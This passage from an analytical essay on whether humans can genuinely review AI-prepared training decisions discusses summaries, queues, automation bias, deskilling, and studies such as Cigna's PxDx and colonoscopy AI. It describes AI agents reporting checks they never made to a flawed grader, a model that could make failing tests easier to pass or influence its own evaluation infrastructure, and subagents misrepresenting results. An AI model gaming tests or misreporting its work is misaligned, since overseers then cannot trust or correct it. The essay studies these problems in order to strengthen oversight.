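where $R$ is how much of the source a reader can reconstruct, $C$ is the attention it costs, and $U$ is whether anyone can act on it. Shortening a summary at first raises its value, because $C$ falls faster than $R$. Below a certain length, the text no longer carries the conditions under which its claims hold, and $U$ collapses. That length depends on the reader's question. Two pages may be plenty for deciding whether to reserve chips for the grader run, and far too little for approving what the run will reward. The danger is that someone writes a summary for the first purpose and someone else uses it for the second. Spitale and Germani call this a prediction, since nobody has yet followed AI summaries from one use to the next.

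Their remedy is to link each claim in a summary to the passage that supports it, so that readers can recover what the summary leaves out. Current systems do this unreliably. In a test they cite of 14 language models, more than 94% of the links worked, but the linked source supported the claim in only 39% to 77% of cases. Better links would help with many errors, but not necessarily with the grader, because a link from "83%" to the grader's own scores would fully support the claim. The head of research would find the false reports only if the link led to the transcripts and she compared them with the answers.

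She can read both the summary and the record, though, and the summary becomes a problem when she reads nothing else. If she had two hours, as in the earlier case, and spent the first fifteen minutes on the summary, her chance of finding a false report would fall only from 90% to 87% ($1-0.75^7$). The summary may also show her other flaws that no transcript contains, such as an excessive budget.

Physicians' ratings of summaries can't show how much worse reviewers decide when they read only the summary, because people may prefer a text that leads them to worse decisions. A direct test would give reviewers equal time and assign them at random to the summary alone, a random part of the record alone, or both. The researchers would plant flaws in some proposals, including flaws that the preparer had missed, and count how many flawed and sound proposals each group rejected. To have an 80% chance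 of detecting a difference between detection rates of 50% and 70%, they would need about 93 independent reviews of flawed proposals in each group. A head of research who sees a few proposals a month would take years to complete that many, so the test would probably have to use other experienced researchers and old proposals whose flaws have since been discovered. The case for relying on summaries would be strong if reviewers with the summary alone did as well as the others, even on flaws that the preparer had missed, but it would fail if they were more confident without doing as well.

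## Time pressure and the number of decisions to review

Reviewers rely on summaries mainly because they lack time to read the full record. They may face a deadline on one decision, a queue of many decisions, or a competitor who gains from every day of delay. These pressures often occur together, but they need different remedies. An extra day helps a reviewer who has one deadline, but does little for a reviewer with a queue if another day's worth of proposals arrives in the meantime. Hiring more reviewers doesn't slow a competitor.

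### Deadlines, queues and rivalry

Under a deadline, people tend to drop the slowest checks. When AI agents have prepared a proposal, the slowest check is usually the independent one, because the recommendation is already on the page. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2022), Charvi Rastogi and colleagues found that people given more time were less likely to anchor on an AI's prediction, that is, to stay close to the first answer they saw. Giving people more time and an explanation when the AI had low confidence improved their decisions in the cases where it was also wrong. This is a sensible use of limited time, but it would not have helped the head of research in the grader example, because her agents were confident in the grader.

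In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2024), Siddharth Swaroop and colleagues had people solve logic puzzles with several kinds of AI assistance. Time pressure changed which kinds helped most, and people who tended to over-rely on the AI used the assistance differently from those who did not. A company therefore can't assume a format that works for unhurried reviewers will also work the evening before a launch. Both experiments used short tasks with known answers, so they provide little evidence of how large the effect would be on a training decision.

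A queue can wear down a reviewer's standards even if no single decision is urgent. Suppose she can answer $\mu$ proposals a day on average, and $\lambda$ arrive. In the simplest queueing model, with random arrivals and random review times, the average number of days from a proposal's arrival to her answer is

$$W=\frac{1}{\mu-\lambda}.$$

If she can answer ten proposals a day and eight arrive, she answers each after half a day on average. If 9.5 arrive, the average wait is two days, and at ten or more the backlog keeps growing. To get the wait back to half a day with 9.5 arriving, she has to answer 11.5 a day, which leaves 13% less time for each. Neither she nor anyone else is likely to notice such a small cut. If arrivals double from eight to 16, she has to cut the time by 44%. The earlier comparison of 10 and 80 proposals a week showed how much control she can lose through such cuts. Her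 attention may also suffer, as it apparently did for the testers who stopped fewer dangerous commands later in a session.

When companies compete, less checking seems worth the money. In the earlier example of a reviewer who ordered 206 one-day investigations, each flawed run she caught cost 51,500 dollars. If her company also counts each day of delay as a 100,000-dollar loss because a competitor gains on it, the cost per flawed run caught rises to about 2.6 million dollars. She is as good at finding flaws as before, but she or her superiors will skip checks they would otherwise have ordered. Some of the loss from delay exists only because the competitor doesn't wait. If both companies took the extra day, neither would fall behind, but neither can count on the other to do so.

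### The oversight gap

How much these pressures matter depends on the amount of work that needs review. Chan and colleagues count someone as having oversight of AI research to the extent that they understand it and exercise informed control over it, for example by checking AI-generated work for errors. They use *oversight demand* for the amount of oversight that the research needs, and *oversight capacity* for the ability to provide it, which includes expertise, working hours and monitoring tools. The *oversight gap* is the difference between the oversight demanded and the oversight achieved:

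$$\text{gap}=\text{demand}-\text{achieved}.$$

Chan and colleagues leave capacity out of the formula because a company can have skilled reviewers and good tools and still not use them, whether to save money or through negligence. They also don't say how much oversight would be enough, since people disagree about how much speed or money to give up for it. They discuss only what would raise or lower the demand for oversight.

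Automating AI research could narrow the gap in several ways. Researchers who no longer write routine code have more time to review. AI agents leave extensive logs, including intermediate reasoning, which makes their work easier to audit than a human colleague's. A company can also monitor them continuously, which people would not accept for themselves. Automated research could produce better or cheaper oversight tools. If AI systems also make fewer mistakes than people, reviewers will have fewer to catch.

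Most of these benefits depend on how the company uses them. Chan and colleagues note that researchers may spend the time they save on making models more capable, which could increase the demand for oversight. Logs are useful only if a person or a tool examines them, and in the grader example the transcripts had been available all along.

The gap between the oversight needed and the oversight people can provide could also widen. AI systems doing research produce more experiments, code and decisions per hour than people do, and all of these may need review. They may also make more errors than people, because of limited ability, reward hacking or poisoned training data. Each decision may matter more if faster progress makes the next model a bigger advance over the last. Meanwhile, companies may employ fewer human researchers, and those who remain may find the results harder to understand and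 may be careless when hurried. In the extreme case, a handful of people with few checks on them would decide whether to develop dangerous capabilities.

Chan and colleagues don't estimate which effects will be stronger. That probably depends on whether AI tools improve at checking work as quickly as AI agents improve at producing it, and on whether companies spend money on the checking. Software companies already have records of both.

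### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to a program's code, which colleagues can review before it is merged into the shared version. The company reached the goal in the tenth month. By then, it labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored.

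| | Before the goal | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer each month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Lines changed in the median pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a human-written review comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold but the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to deal with. For every 100 pull requests before, there were now about 310. Human reviewers wrote comments on about 65 of these, up from 39, while the number without a human comment quadrupled from 61 to about 245. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many without comment as before.

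The merge rate changed little, falling from 91% to 85%, and the share of pull requests that reverse an earlier change fell slightly. Developers who had merged an AI-authored change were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature. If the loss of human review had let through a lot of obviously broken code, these measures should have shown it. The results are also some evidence that the automated reviewers were useful, or that the human reviews they replaced had not caught much. Even before the goal, people had approved about half of all pull requests without writing a comment.

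The flat rates are much weaker evidence that quality held up. The merge rate can't reveal a drop in quality if reviewers have become more lenient, and a defective change is reversed only if somebody notices the defect. Suppose that 10% of changes have a serious defect and reviewers catch 60% of those, so that 4% of changes go through with a defect. If developers notice half of these within a few weeks and reverse them, the reversals amount to 2% of changes. Now suppose that reviewers catch only 30%, so that 7% go through. The reversals still amount to 2% if developers notice only two in seven. That could easily happen, because people who no longer read the code are less likely to notice later that something is wrong with it. He and colleagues say that they found no sudden drop in quality but cannot rule out some loss of quality, since their measures miss defects that appear late and code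 that is hard to maintain.

A flawed grader would be even harder to detect from such figures. It runs without errors and raises the score it is supposed to raise, so nobody has an obvious reason to reverse it.

The company also suited AI tools unusually well, with no limit on their use and many new code repositories, so other firms may not see the same growth in output. An AI developer is probably more like this company than most firms are. Anthropic reports that Claude writes about 80% of its code, but this figure doesn't measure how much of that code anyone read.

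### How long a review takes

In the same company, AI-authored pull requests took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge than other pull requests by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They also drew about 9% more human comments. The 20% is elapsed time, which can include weekends and other periods when nobody is reading the change, so it is not necessarily a sign of more careful review.

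The queue probably explains part of the delay. Among pull requests that received a written human comment, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours before the growth began, 114 hours at the peak in 2025, and about 73 hours in 2026. Delays across the whole company fell sooner because fewer changes went through this kind of review. The company routed work around human review and did not review any faster, according to He and colleagues.

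Open-source projects show the opposite pattern in elapsed time. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that pull requests written by people together with AI closed faster than those written by people or AI alone. Most of these jointly written pull requests closed without an explicit review. Among these, the ones from contributors with little or no ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than the ones from core members. Outsiders know the code less well, so one would expect their changes to get more scrutiny. However, the AI may have handled simpler changes for them, such as correcting typos, for which quick approval is not a concern.

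Bodkin and colleagues studied code closer to AI development in 2,135 open-source repositories from 224 organisations. By the end of the period, at least 17% of pull requests showed traces of AI use. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without such traces, the same share as in early 2024. The rate for those with traces was typically about eight percentage points lower. But the gap disappears when the researchers weight the results by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for it. For "fleet operators", contributors who run many agents, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. The researchers found no sign of AI in any pull request from early 2024, so colleagues were already reviewing these contributors' work less often than other people's before agents were in use.

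Together, these studies suggest that a large volume of work reduces review more than AI authorship does. None of them measures how long a person spent reading a change, which the time condition for genuine approval would require. Chan and colleagues propose tracking researchers' working time automatically, partly to see how much of it goes to oversight. Such software could show how long a reviewer had a transcript open, but not whether she was thinking about it.

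### Approvals that took seconds

Two organisations outside AI development have faced detailed reports that their staff approved a computer's output within seconds. Both disputed the reports.

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on how Cigna, one of the largest American health insurers, denied claims. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's PxDx system compared each claim's diagnosis with a list of approved tests and procedures, and flagged mismatches. According to former employees, doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening the patients' files. Internal records showed that the doctors denied more than 300,000 claims over two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

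Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and denied that its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but declined to give details. It said the system sped up payment for routine screenings and that patients had already received the care in question. In a statement that July, Cigna (2023) added that the process covered a small number of relatively low-cost procedures.

Nobody in this account was working against a deadline. At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would take 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working full time for the two months. The executive who built the system said that reviewing small claims individually had cost more than paying them. So the doctors' signatures probably involved very little review of individual claims, and the decision that mattered was what to put on the list. Someone may have reviewed the list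 carefully, much as the head of research could genuinely approve a rule for replacing graders. But the company learned little from its mistakes, since by its own estimate only 5% of people would appeal. One person who did appeal, a physician, waited seven months after a $350 blood test for an outside doctor to find it medically necessary.

The second report concerns the war in Gaza. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew-language partner Local Call published an investigation by Yuval Abraham, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. It described Lavender, an AI system that marked people as suspected members of armed groups. According to an extract in Longreads (2024), officers early in the war could adopt Lavender's lists without checking why it had chosen someone or looking at the raw intelligence. One source said people often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent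 about 20 seconds on each target, just to make sure the target was male. The Guardian's *'The Machine Did It Coldly'* quotes an officer who reviewed targets, "dozens of them every day", and felt the officer's own work added nothing except a stamp of approval.

The IDF, Israel's military, replied that it uses no AI system to identify terrorist operatives. It described the software as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and said the output was not a list of people the army could attack. Its directives require analysts to examine each target independently, and its procedures require a separate assessment of the expected military advantage and civilian harm.

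The officers spoke anonymously, so their account is hard to check. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) finds it partly consistent with the army's reply, and identifies the main legal and ethical issue as whether analysts vetted the targets again after the computer's initial screening and before passing them on for a strike. The IDF's reply mostly describes what its rules require, while the officers describe what they did. Hurried analysts can fail to follow a rule that requires independent examination.

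If the officers' account is right, they checked only whether each target was male. Twenty seconds was enough for that, but not to establish whether he was a combatant. The system was reportedly 90% accurate, so an officer who approved 40 names in a day would have let through about four wrong ones, minus any women the check caught. Reviewers of training decisions can fall into the same habit if they always check the budget and the start date, which take seconds, and leave the grader to someone else.

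### Claude Opus 4.6 and its own tests

AI developers have also described hurried work of this kind. The clearest example is a short passage in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the report on the model's abilities and safety that Anthropic published with it in February 2026. According to the card, staff used the model extensively to "debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyze results, and fix issues under time pressure". Anthropic acknowledges in the card that a misaligned model could therefore have influenced the system meant to measure its capabilities.

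Anthropic did not think the risk was significant, for two reasons. It believed that models trained with its current methods were unlikely to have coherent, dangerous goals of their own, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is somewhat circular if Anthropic looked for that evidence using infrastructure that the model had helped to repair, and the card doesn't specify which parts the model helped with. The finding did not depend entirely on that infrastructure, since Anthropic also drew on outside testers, staff experience with the model and techniques for examining its internal workings.

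Both reasons also address only deliberate sabotage. A model with no goals can make a mistake in a test, or "fix" a failing test by making it easier to pass, and a tired engineer may accept the change because the error message has gone. The same card reports that Opus 4.6 was sometimes too ready to take risky actions when coding without asking permission. Anthropic seems to recognise this wider problem. It warns that, as models improve and schedules remain tight, teams "may accept code changes they don't fully understand", and says it is monitoring the risk and working on mitigations.

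How much a bug in the test code could have mattered depended on the capability being assessed. One of the main decisions at the time was whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, which would have triggered stricter requirements. The model had already exceeded most of the relevant test thresholds, so Anthropic relied mainly on qualitative impressions and a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought it could do the job. A bug would hardly have changed their answers. For other dangerous capabilities, Anthropic used the highest score that any version of the model had achieved during training. That protects against one version doing unusually badly, but not against a bug that lowered every version's score.

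The decisions in this case were about safety levels and release. But Anthropic runs such evaluations throughout training, and if a developer used their results to decide whether to continue a run, the same errors would affect that decision. The passage is also useful because Anthropic disclosed the practice voluntarily, at a time when it judged the risk to be low.

### Small decisions inside a long run

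Time pressure is a poor excuse for approving a large training run without examining it. Such a run takes weeks or months, its preparation takes longer, and nobody has to approve it in 20 seconds. A company makes few of these decisions, and each has an obvious moment when several senior people can examine it. A few days' delay is small compared with the length of the run.

But most choices that shape a model are much smaller. Teams adjust graders, reweight tasks, tighten data filters and repair broken environments, often during training. When a run crashes or its loss jumps, engineers may go back to an earlier checkpoint, skip some of the data or change a setting before restarting. Chan and colleagues describe monitoring large runs as particularly tricky, with heuristics and on-the-fly interventions. These decisions are urgent even when the run is long. In the earlier cluster example, an hour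 spent thinking about a restart costs 20,000 dollars.

Suppose that agents propose 200 such changes during a three-week run. Reviewing each for an hour would take 200 hours, but a reviewer has only 120 working hours in three weeks. If each change has a 1% chance of a material flaw, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is flawed is 87% ($1-0.99^{200}$). A reviewer who catches half of the flaws lowers the chance that at least one gets through to 63%.

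Small changes can also add up to damage when none of them is flawed on its own. Suppose agents revise a data filter 50 times to remove low-quality text, and each revision happens to discard 1% of the remaining documents in which a writer admits to being unsure. Each revision looks harmless, and a reviewer would be right to approve it. After all 50, only 61% of those documents are left ($0.99^{50}$), so the model has fewer examples of people admitting doubt. A reviewer would see the 39% loss if she compared the final data with the original, but not if she looked at each proposal separately.

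Checkpoints make some of this reversible, but going back costs more with each day of training that has to be discarded. In the same cluster, undoing a flawed change costs $960,000 in computing if someone finds the flaw after two days, and about $6.7 million after two weeks. By then, even a reviewer who fully understands the flaw may prefer to let the run finish and hope that later training will correct it.

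## What a reviewer must know, and how that knowledge is lost

More time helps a reviewer only if she knows what to look for. In the grader example, the head of research could have spent a week with the transcripts and still approved the run if she never thought to compare the reported checks with the model's steps. Genuine approval requires different knowledge for a training objective, a dataset and a training run, and people may lose that knowledge once AI systems do the work that used to teach it.

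### What each decision requires

A reviewer who approves a training objective has to judge whether the grader rewards the behaviour the company wants, and how a model could score highly without behaving that way. For a dataset, the reviewer has to predict what a model will learn from documents nobody has read, and what it will fail to learn because a filter removed the examples. For a training run, the reviewer has to judge whether the results of small pilots will hold at full scale, and which signs during the run should lead someone to stop it.

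| Decision | What a test can settle | What takes experience |
|---|---|---|
| Training objective | How often the grader agrees with human raters; whether a known trick fools it | Which new tricks training is likely to find |
| Dataset | The number of duplicates; the share of each source; whether exam questions have leaked in | How a missing kind of document will affect the model |
| Training run | Whether the code works; what the run will cost | Whether a pilot's result will hold at scale; when an odd curve is a reason to stop |

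What belongs in each column changes over time. A person could test the flawed grader by writing ten answers that claim checks nobody made and seeing how it scores them. That takes a few minutes and no expertise, but only someone who suspects this kind of cheating would think of doing it. Once a company has seen a failure, it can often write a routine test for it. Experienced reviewers are therefore most useful for catching failures that nobody has written a test for yet, such as the sycophancy of the GPT-4o update.

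### Knowing the subject and knowing the preparer

A reviewer can know a lot about graders but very little about the agents that wrote the one she is reviewing. She can recognise a flaw when she sees it because she knows the subject, but when she can't check everything, knowing the preparer helps her decide where to look. Suppose a proposal has a flaw in one of its five parts, and she has time to examine only one. If flaws are equally common in all five, she has a 20% chance of picking the flawed part. If she knows that this preparer makes 60% of its mistakes in choosing data, examining the data raises that chance to 60%.

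Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, measured rough versions of both kinds of knowledge in about 9,000 adults from nine countries. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds, an AI or a human analyst then gave them advice, which could be wrong, and they could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI from quiz questions, familiarity and experience, and measured their skill at the task in five practice rounds.

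In the statistical model, people with the least background in AI changed their answer after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Participants who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who got every round right. These rates understate how often people gave way when the advice disagreed with their first answer, because the advice often agreed with it and gave them no reason to switch.

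Switching less often is no improvement if the advice is good. But among people who did badly in practice, those with more background in AI also used the advice better, and the share of their switches that corrected a mistake rose with that background from about 50% to nearly 70%. The estimate for the top of the scale is uncertain because only 25 of the 9,016 participants fully answered both quiz questions. Knowing about AI in general is a poor substitute for knowing how a particular preparer behaves. Still, the results suggest some caution about an executive or board member who uses AI tools every day but has never trained a model.

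### Experts who received wrong advice

Long experience only partly protected radiologists from wrong suggestions in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard scale for breast images. They believed that a new AI product had suggested a rating for each one, but the researchers had simulated the product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

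| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings with a right suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced group got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. Experience improved accuracy in those cases but made little difference when the suggestion was right. If only one suggestion in a hundred were wrong, the least experienced readers would be right 79% of the time and the most experienced 82%. A company whose agents usually prepare sound proposals would similarly struggle to tell its best reviewers from its worst by their results.

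The figures measure how people respond to supposed AI advice in an experiment where almost a third of the later suggestions were wrong, not how often radiologists go wrong in a clinic. Experts resisted bad advice in another study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked an aneurysm that did not exist, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63% to 23%. It fell from 60% to 47% among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% among the very experienced. Each group made only 30 readings in each condition, so the study could have missed a modest effect on the experts.

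A reviewer may recognise a problem and still not act on it. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents rated breast images and separately decided how to manage each patient. In 19.4% of the cases they rated correctly despite a wrong AI estimate, they still changed the patient's management to follow the AI. A reviewer could likewise note that a grader reads only final answers, then approve the run because the agents rated the risk as low. But the residents were trainees, and a head of research may be more willing to act on her own judgement.

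### How supervisors lose the skill they need

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why automation can make the remaining human work harder. The paper was mainly about industrial plants, where engineers automated whatever they could and left the operator to watch the controls and take over when something went wrong. The plant was probably behaving unusually at that moment, so the operator needed more skill than average. But the operator had been watching instead of practising, and skills deteriorate without use.

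Knowledge declines along with manual skill. Bainbridge argued that people learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing the result, and that they understand and remember little of what they are taught in a classroom without practical exercises. The first generation of supervisors could draw on what they had learned as manual operators, but nobody could expect later generations to have that knowledge. Similarly, a reviewer in 2026 may well have written graders and rescued failing runs herself, while her successor may only have approved such work.

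Automation can also hide the signs of trouble. A controller that keeps correcting for a fault holds the readings steady until the fault is too large to correct. Similarly, if agents patch a training run each time its loss jumps, the reviewer may see a healthy-looking curve. Keeping a log might not help her, because, as Bainbridge observed, people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. The most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in operator training, because their operators rarely have to step in.

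The comparison with AI development has limits. Bainbridge's operators sometimes had to act within minutes, while a reviewer can usually look things up, ask a colleague or repeat an experiment. It therefore matters little if she loses fast reactions, but more if she loses her sense of what usually goes wrong, because she can't look up a danger she hasn't thought of.

### Colonoscopy and programming with AI

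The best-known test of such skill loss comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to detect polyps in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

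In colonoscopies done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before AI was introduced and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The researchers told The Hospitalist that they had expected experienced clinicians to be less affected, and that the drop was larger in centres that started with higher detection rates. Doctors in those centres may have had more skill to lose, or the pattern could be chance, since unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

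The study was observational, so other changes may explain the drop. The number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, and Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London said the heavier workload may have been responsible (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the patients in the two periods differed and that the study did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel. The average number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not change. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over an average of nearly 28 years. If the AI caused the drop, the doctors may have changed how they searched without forgetting what adenomas look like.

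A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no lasting loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of colonoscopies before using AI and 27.2% after they stopped. However, the confidence interval also allows a fall to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one.

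The two studies also differ in that the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI, while the Polish doctors alternated between working with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that a loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. A reviewer at an AI company is more like the Polish doctors, since she works with AI every day and only occasionally has to examine something unaided. But all these doctors still performed colonoscopies themselves, so neither study tests Bainbridge's prediction about people who have stopped doing the work for years.

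People who learn a skill with AI from the start may never fully acquire it. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin randomly assigned programmers to learn an unfamiliar code library with or without an AI assistant. Those with the assistant understood the library's concepts less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and were not significantly faster on average. Programmers who used the assistant in ways that kept them thinking about the problem still learned well. The trial covered one library and a short period, but reading and debugging are the parts of programming closest to a reviewer's job.

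### Authors who judged AI agents' papers

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which the reviewers knew the problem unusually well. The researchers gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect that new data no longer resemble the data a model expects. For each question, the agents had six days, $3,000 for model use and further computing credits. The original papers' authors then graded the agents' papers as if for a conference.

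The reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but had discarded their ideas too soon, after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. One agent tried several signals for detecting changed data, found that none worked, and argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap".

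The reviewers had spent months on the same questions and noticed that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. That presumably helped them see how much the agents had left untried. A reader without this background would have seen a long list of real experiments and a cautious negative conclusion.

The experiment shows that reviewers with deep knowledge can confidently reject weak AI research, but it doesn't measure how reliably they detect it. Two rejections out of two are compatible with a detection rate as low as 22% ($0.22^2\approx0.05$), and these papers had glaring faults. Neither paper was good, so the experiment also doesn't show how often such reviewers reject sound work. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, had their own approaches to defend and were co-authors of the evaluation. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge these biases, and add that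 some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent.

There was no comparison group of reviewers who knew less. The nearest evidence comes from 2014 and 2021, when NeurIPS had two committees review the same papers. According to Kirgis and colleagues, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round. Conference reviewers often lack expertise in the exact question, so the disagreement fits the idea that deep knowledge matters. But those papers predated AI research agents, and committees of experts might also have disagreed. A better test would give the same AI-written papers to the original authors and to ordinary researchers, without revealing who or what wrote them.

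The researchers had gained their knowledge by doing the research themselves. If a company hands such projects to agents, nobody there will have spent months on the question when the results arrive. The company can repeat this kind of review only while some of its people still do their own research.

Both reviewers also knew more about the question than the agents did. Bainbridge described the opposite case, in which a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to check them. She called this "an impossible task". Such checking may be possible where it is much easier than solving the problem, as with the marked route through a maze. A reviewer who couldn't have invented a new training method can still see whether it lowers the loss on data the model has never seen. She has no such measure for a claim that a new objective will make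 the model more honest in situations nobody has tried, so she must rely on her own judgement, which may be worse than the agents'.

The experiment also revealed some things about the preparers. Anyone who has read about it would know to ask agents how large their datasets were and which ideas they dropped on the first day. The agents' behavior was hard to predict. Before the experiments, Kirgis and colleagues surveyed twelve collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation and policy. Most correctly expected the agents to take shortcuts. But nine of the eleven who answered another question expected them to get stuck in technical errors, and the agents overcame all but one of these errors. Seven of eleven expected cherry-picked results, but a review of the logs found no significant cherry-picking. Knowledge of how agents behave may also go out of date quickly. GPT-5.6 Sol repeated most of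 the failures in a further run, but it used up its budget in about two days, whereas the Claude agents had left more than half of theirs unspent.

### Managers who approve work they cannot do

Managers have long approved work they couldn't do themselves. Hospital directors approve surgical programmes, and ministers approve bridges without being able to calculate the loads. Few large organisations could function if approval required the expert's own knowledge, which is a good reason not to demand that reviewers match their preparers' expertise. But directors and ministers have relied chiefly on the expert's track record, the opinions of rival experts, and the expert's liability for mistakes, and only some of these safeguards are available when an AI system prepares the decision.

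A surgeon builds up a track record over decades, but developers replace their models every few months, and a new model may fail where the old one did not. Suppose a model prepares 20 major proposals before its successor arrives, and all 20 turn out well. The company can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 14% of such proposals are flawed ($0.86^{20}\approx0.05$), and even this assumes that flaws come to light. AI preparers are easier to assess than surgeons in one respect, because a company can test a new model on hundreds of old cases with known outcomes before trusting it with a real one. However, those cases can cover only the kinds of flaw the company has already discovered.

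A company can have another developer's model criticise a proposal within minutes. In the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues, AI reviewers found many of the faults that the human experts later raised, but they listed the fatal ones alongside numerous minor ones, and the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing course. One lenient reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight. A head of research with several AI critics would still need to know enough about the subject to decide which objection matters. Outside evaluators could help her if the company let them see the proposal in time.

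Liability is the hardest to replace. An engineer who approves an unsafe bridge can lose her licence, and she knows this while doing the calculations. No court can fine an AI model or strike it off a register, so any penalty falls on the company or on the people who relied on the model. The company therefore has a reason to test its preparers, but that reason is weak if nobody can trace the harm to a particular grader.

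Fear of liability also encourages experts to admit their doubts. The agents in the experiment were fairly candid without that fear, and gave up their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. Subagents hallucinated or misrepresented results five times, and the agent in charge caught the problem each time. If agents are as candid about training proposals, a reviewer will at least hear about the problems the agents know of.

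## Ways to make approval genuine, and the case for not relying on it

Candour from the agents would not have saved the grader run, because they had not noticed the flaw either. The head of research needed a way to find it herself, and her company needed to know how often she would find such flaws. The possible remedies take anywhere from fifteen minutes to years of record-keeping, and none meets all five conditions for genuine approval. Some critics conclude that the effort should go into something other than approval.

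### Judging before seeing the recommendation

A reviewer can write down her own view before she opens the agents' recommendation. This mainly helps meet the dependence condition, since her answer no longer starts from theirs. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021) with 199 people, who used a simulated AI to help them find lower-carbohydrate ingredients for meals. Some decided first and could then revise, some had to wait for the advice, and some saw it only on request. These participants followed wrong advice less often than people who got advice and an explanation straight away. However, participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, and people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

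*Who Goes First?* (2022), a study by Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues of 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays, found a drawback to recording a provisional opinion before seeing the AI's. Radiologists who did so agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and when they disagreed with it, they were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Committing early can apparently make people stubborn as well as independent. It doesn't protect them from persuasion either, since the analysts who had stated a preference before Claude Code argued against it still changed their minds 60% of the time.

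Before seeing any evidence for a training proposal, the head of research could read just the goal and the grader's criteria, then spend fifteen minutes writing down how a model might score well without checking anything. Asking her for a yes or no at that stage would be pointless. But "it could claim to have checked" is easy to think of, and she would then have noticed that the summary contained no evidence against it. A reviewer who knows little about graders might think of nothing, so the exercise works only for reviewers who already meet the understanding condition.

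### Random samples of the raw record

Reading some transcripts serves the information condition. If a fraction $p$ of the transcripts show a flaw, the number that the reviewer must read for a 95% chance of meeting it at least once is

$$n=\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For the flawed grader, where a quarter of the transcripts contain a false report, $n$ is 11, which would take less than three hours at fifteen minutes per transcript. It rises to 59 for a flaw in one transcript out of twenty, and to 299 for a flaw in one out of a hundred, which would take almost two working weeks.

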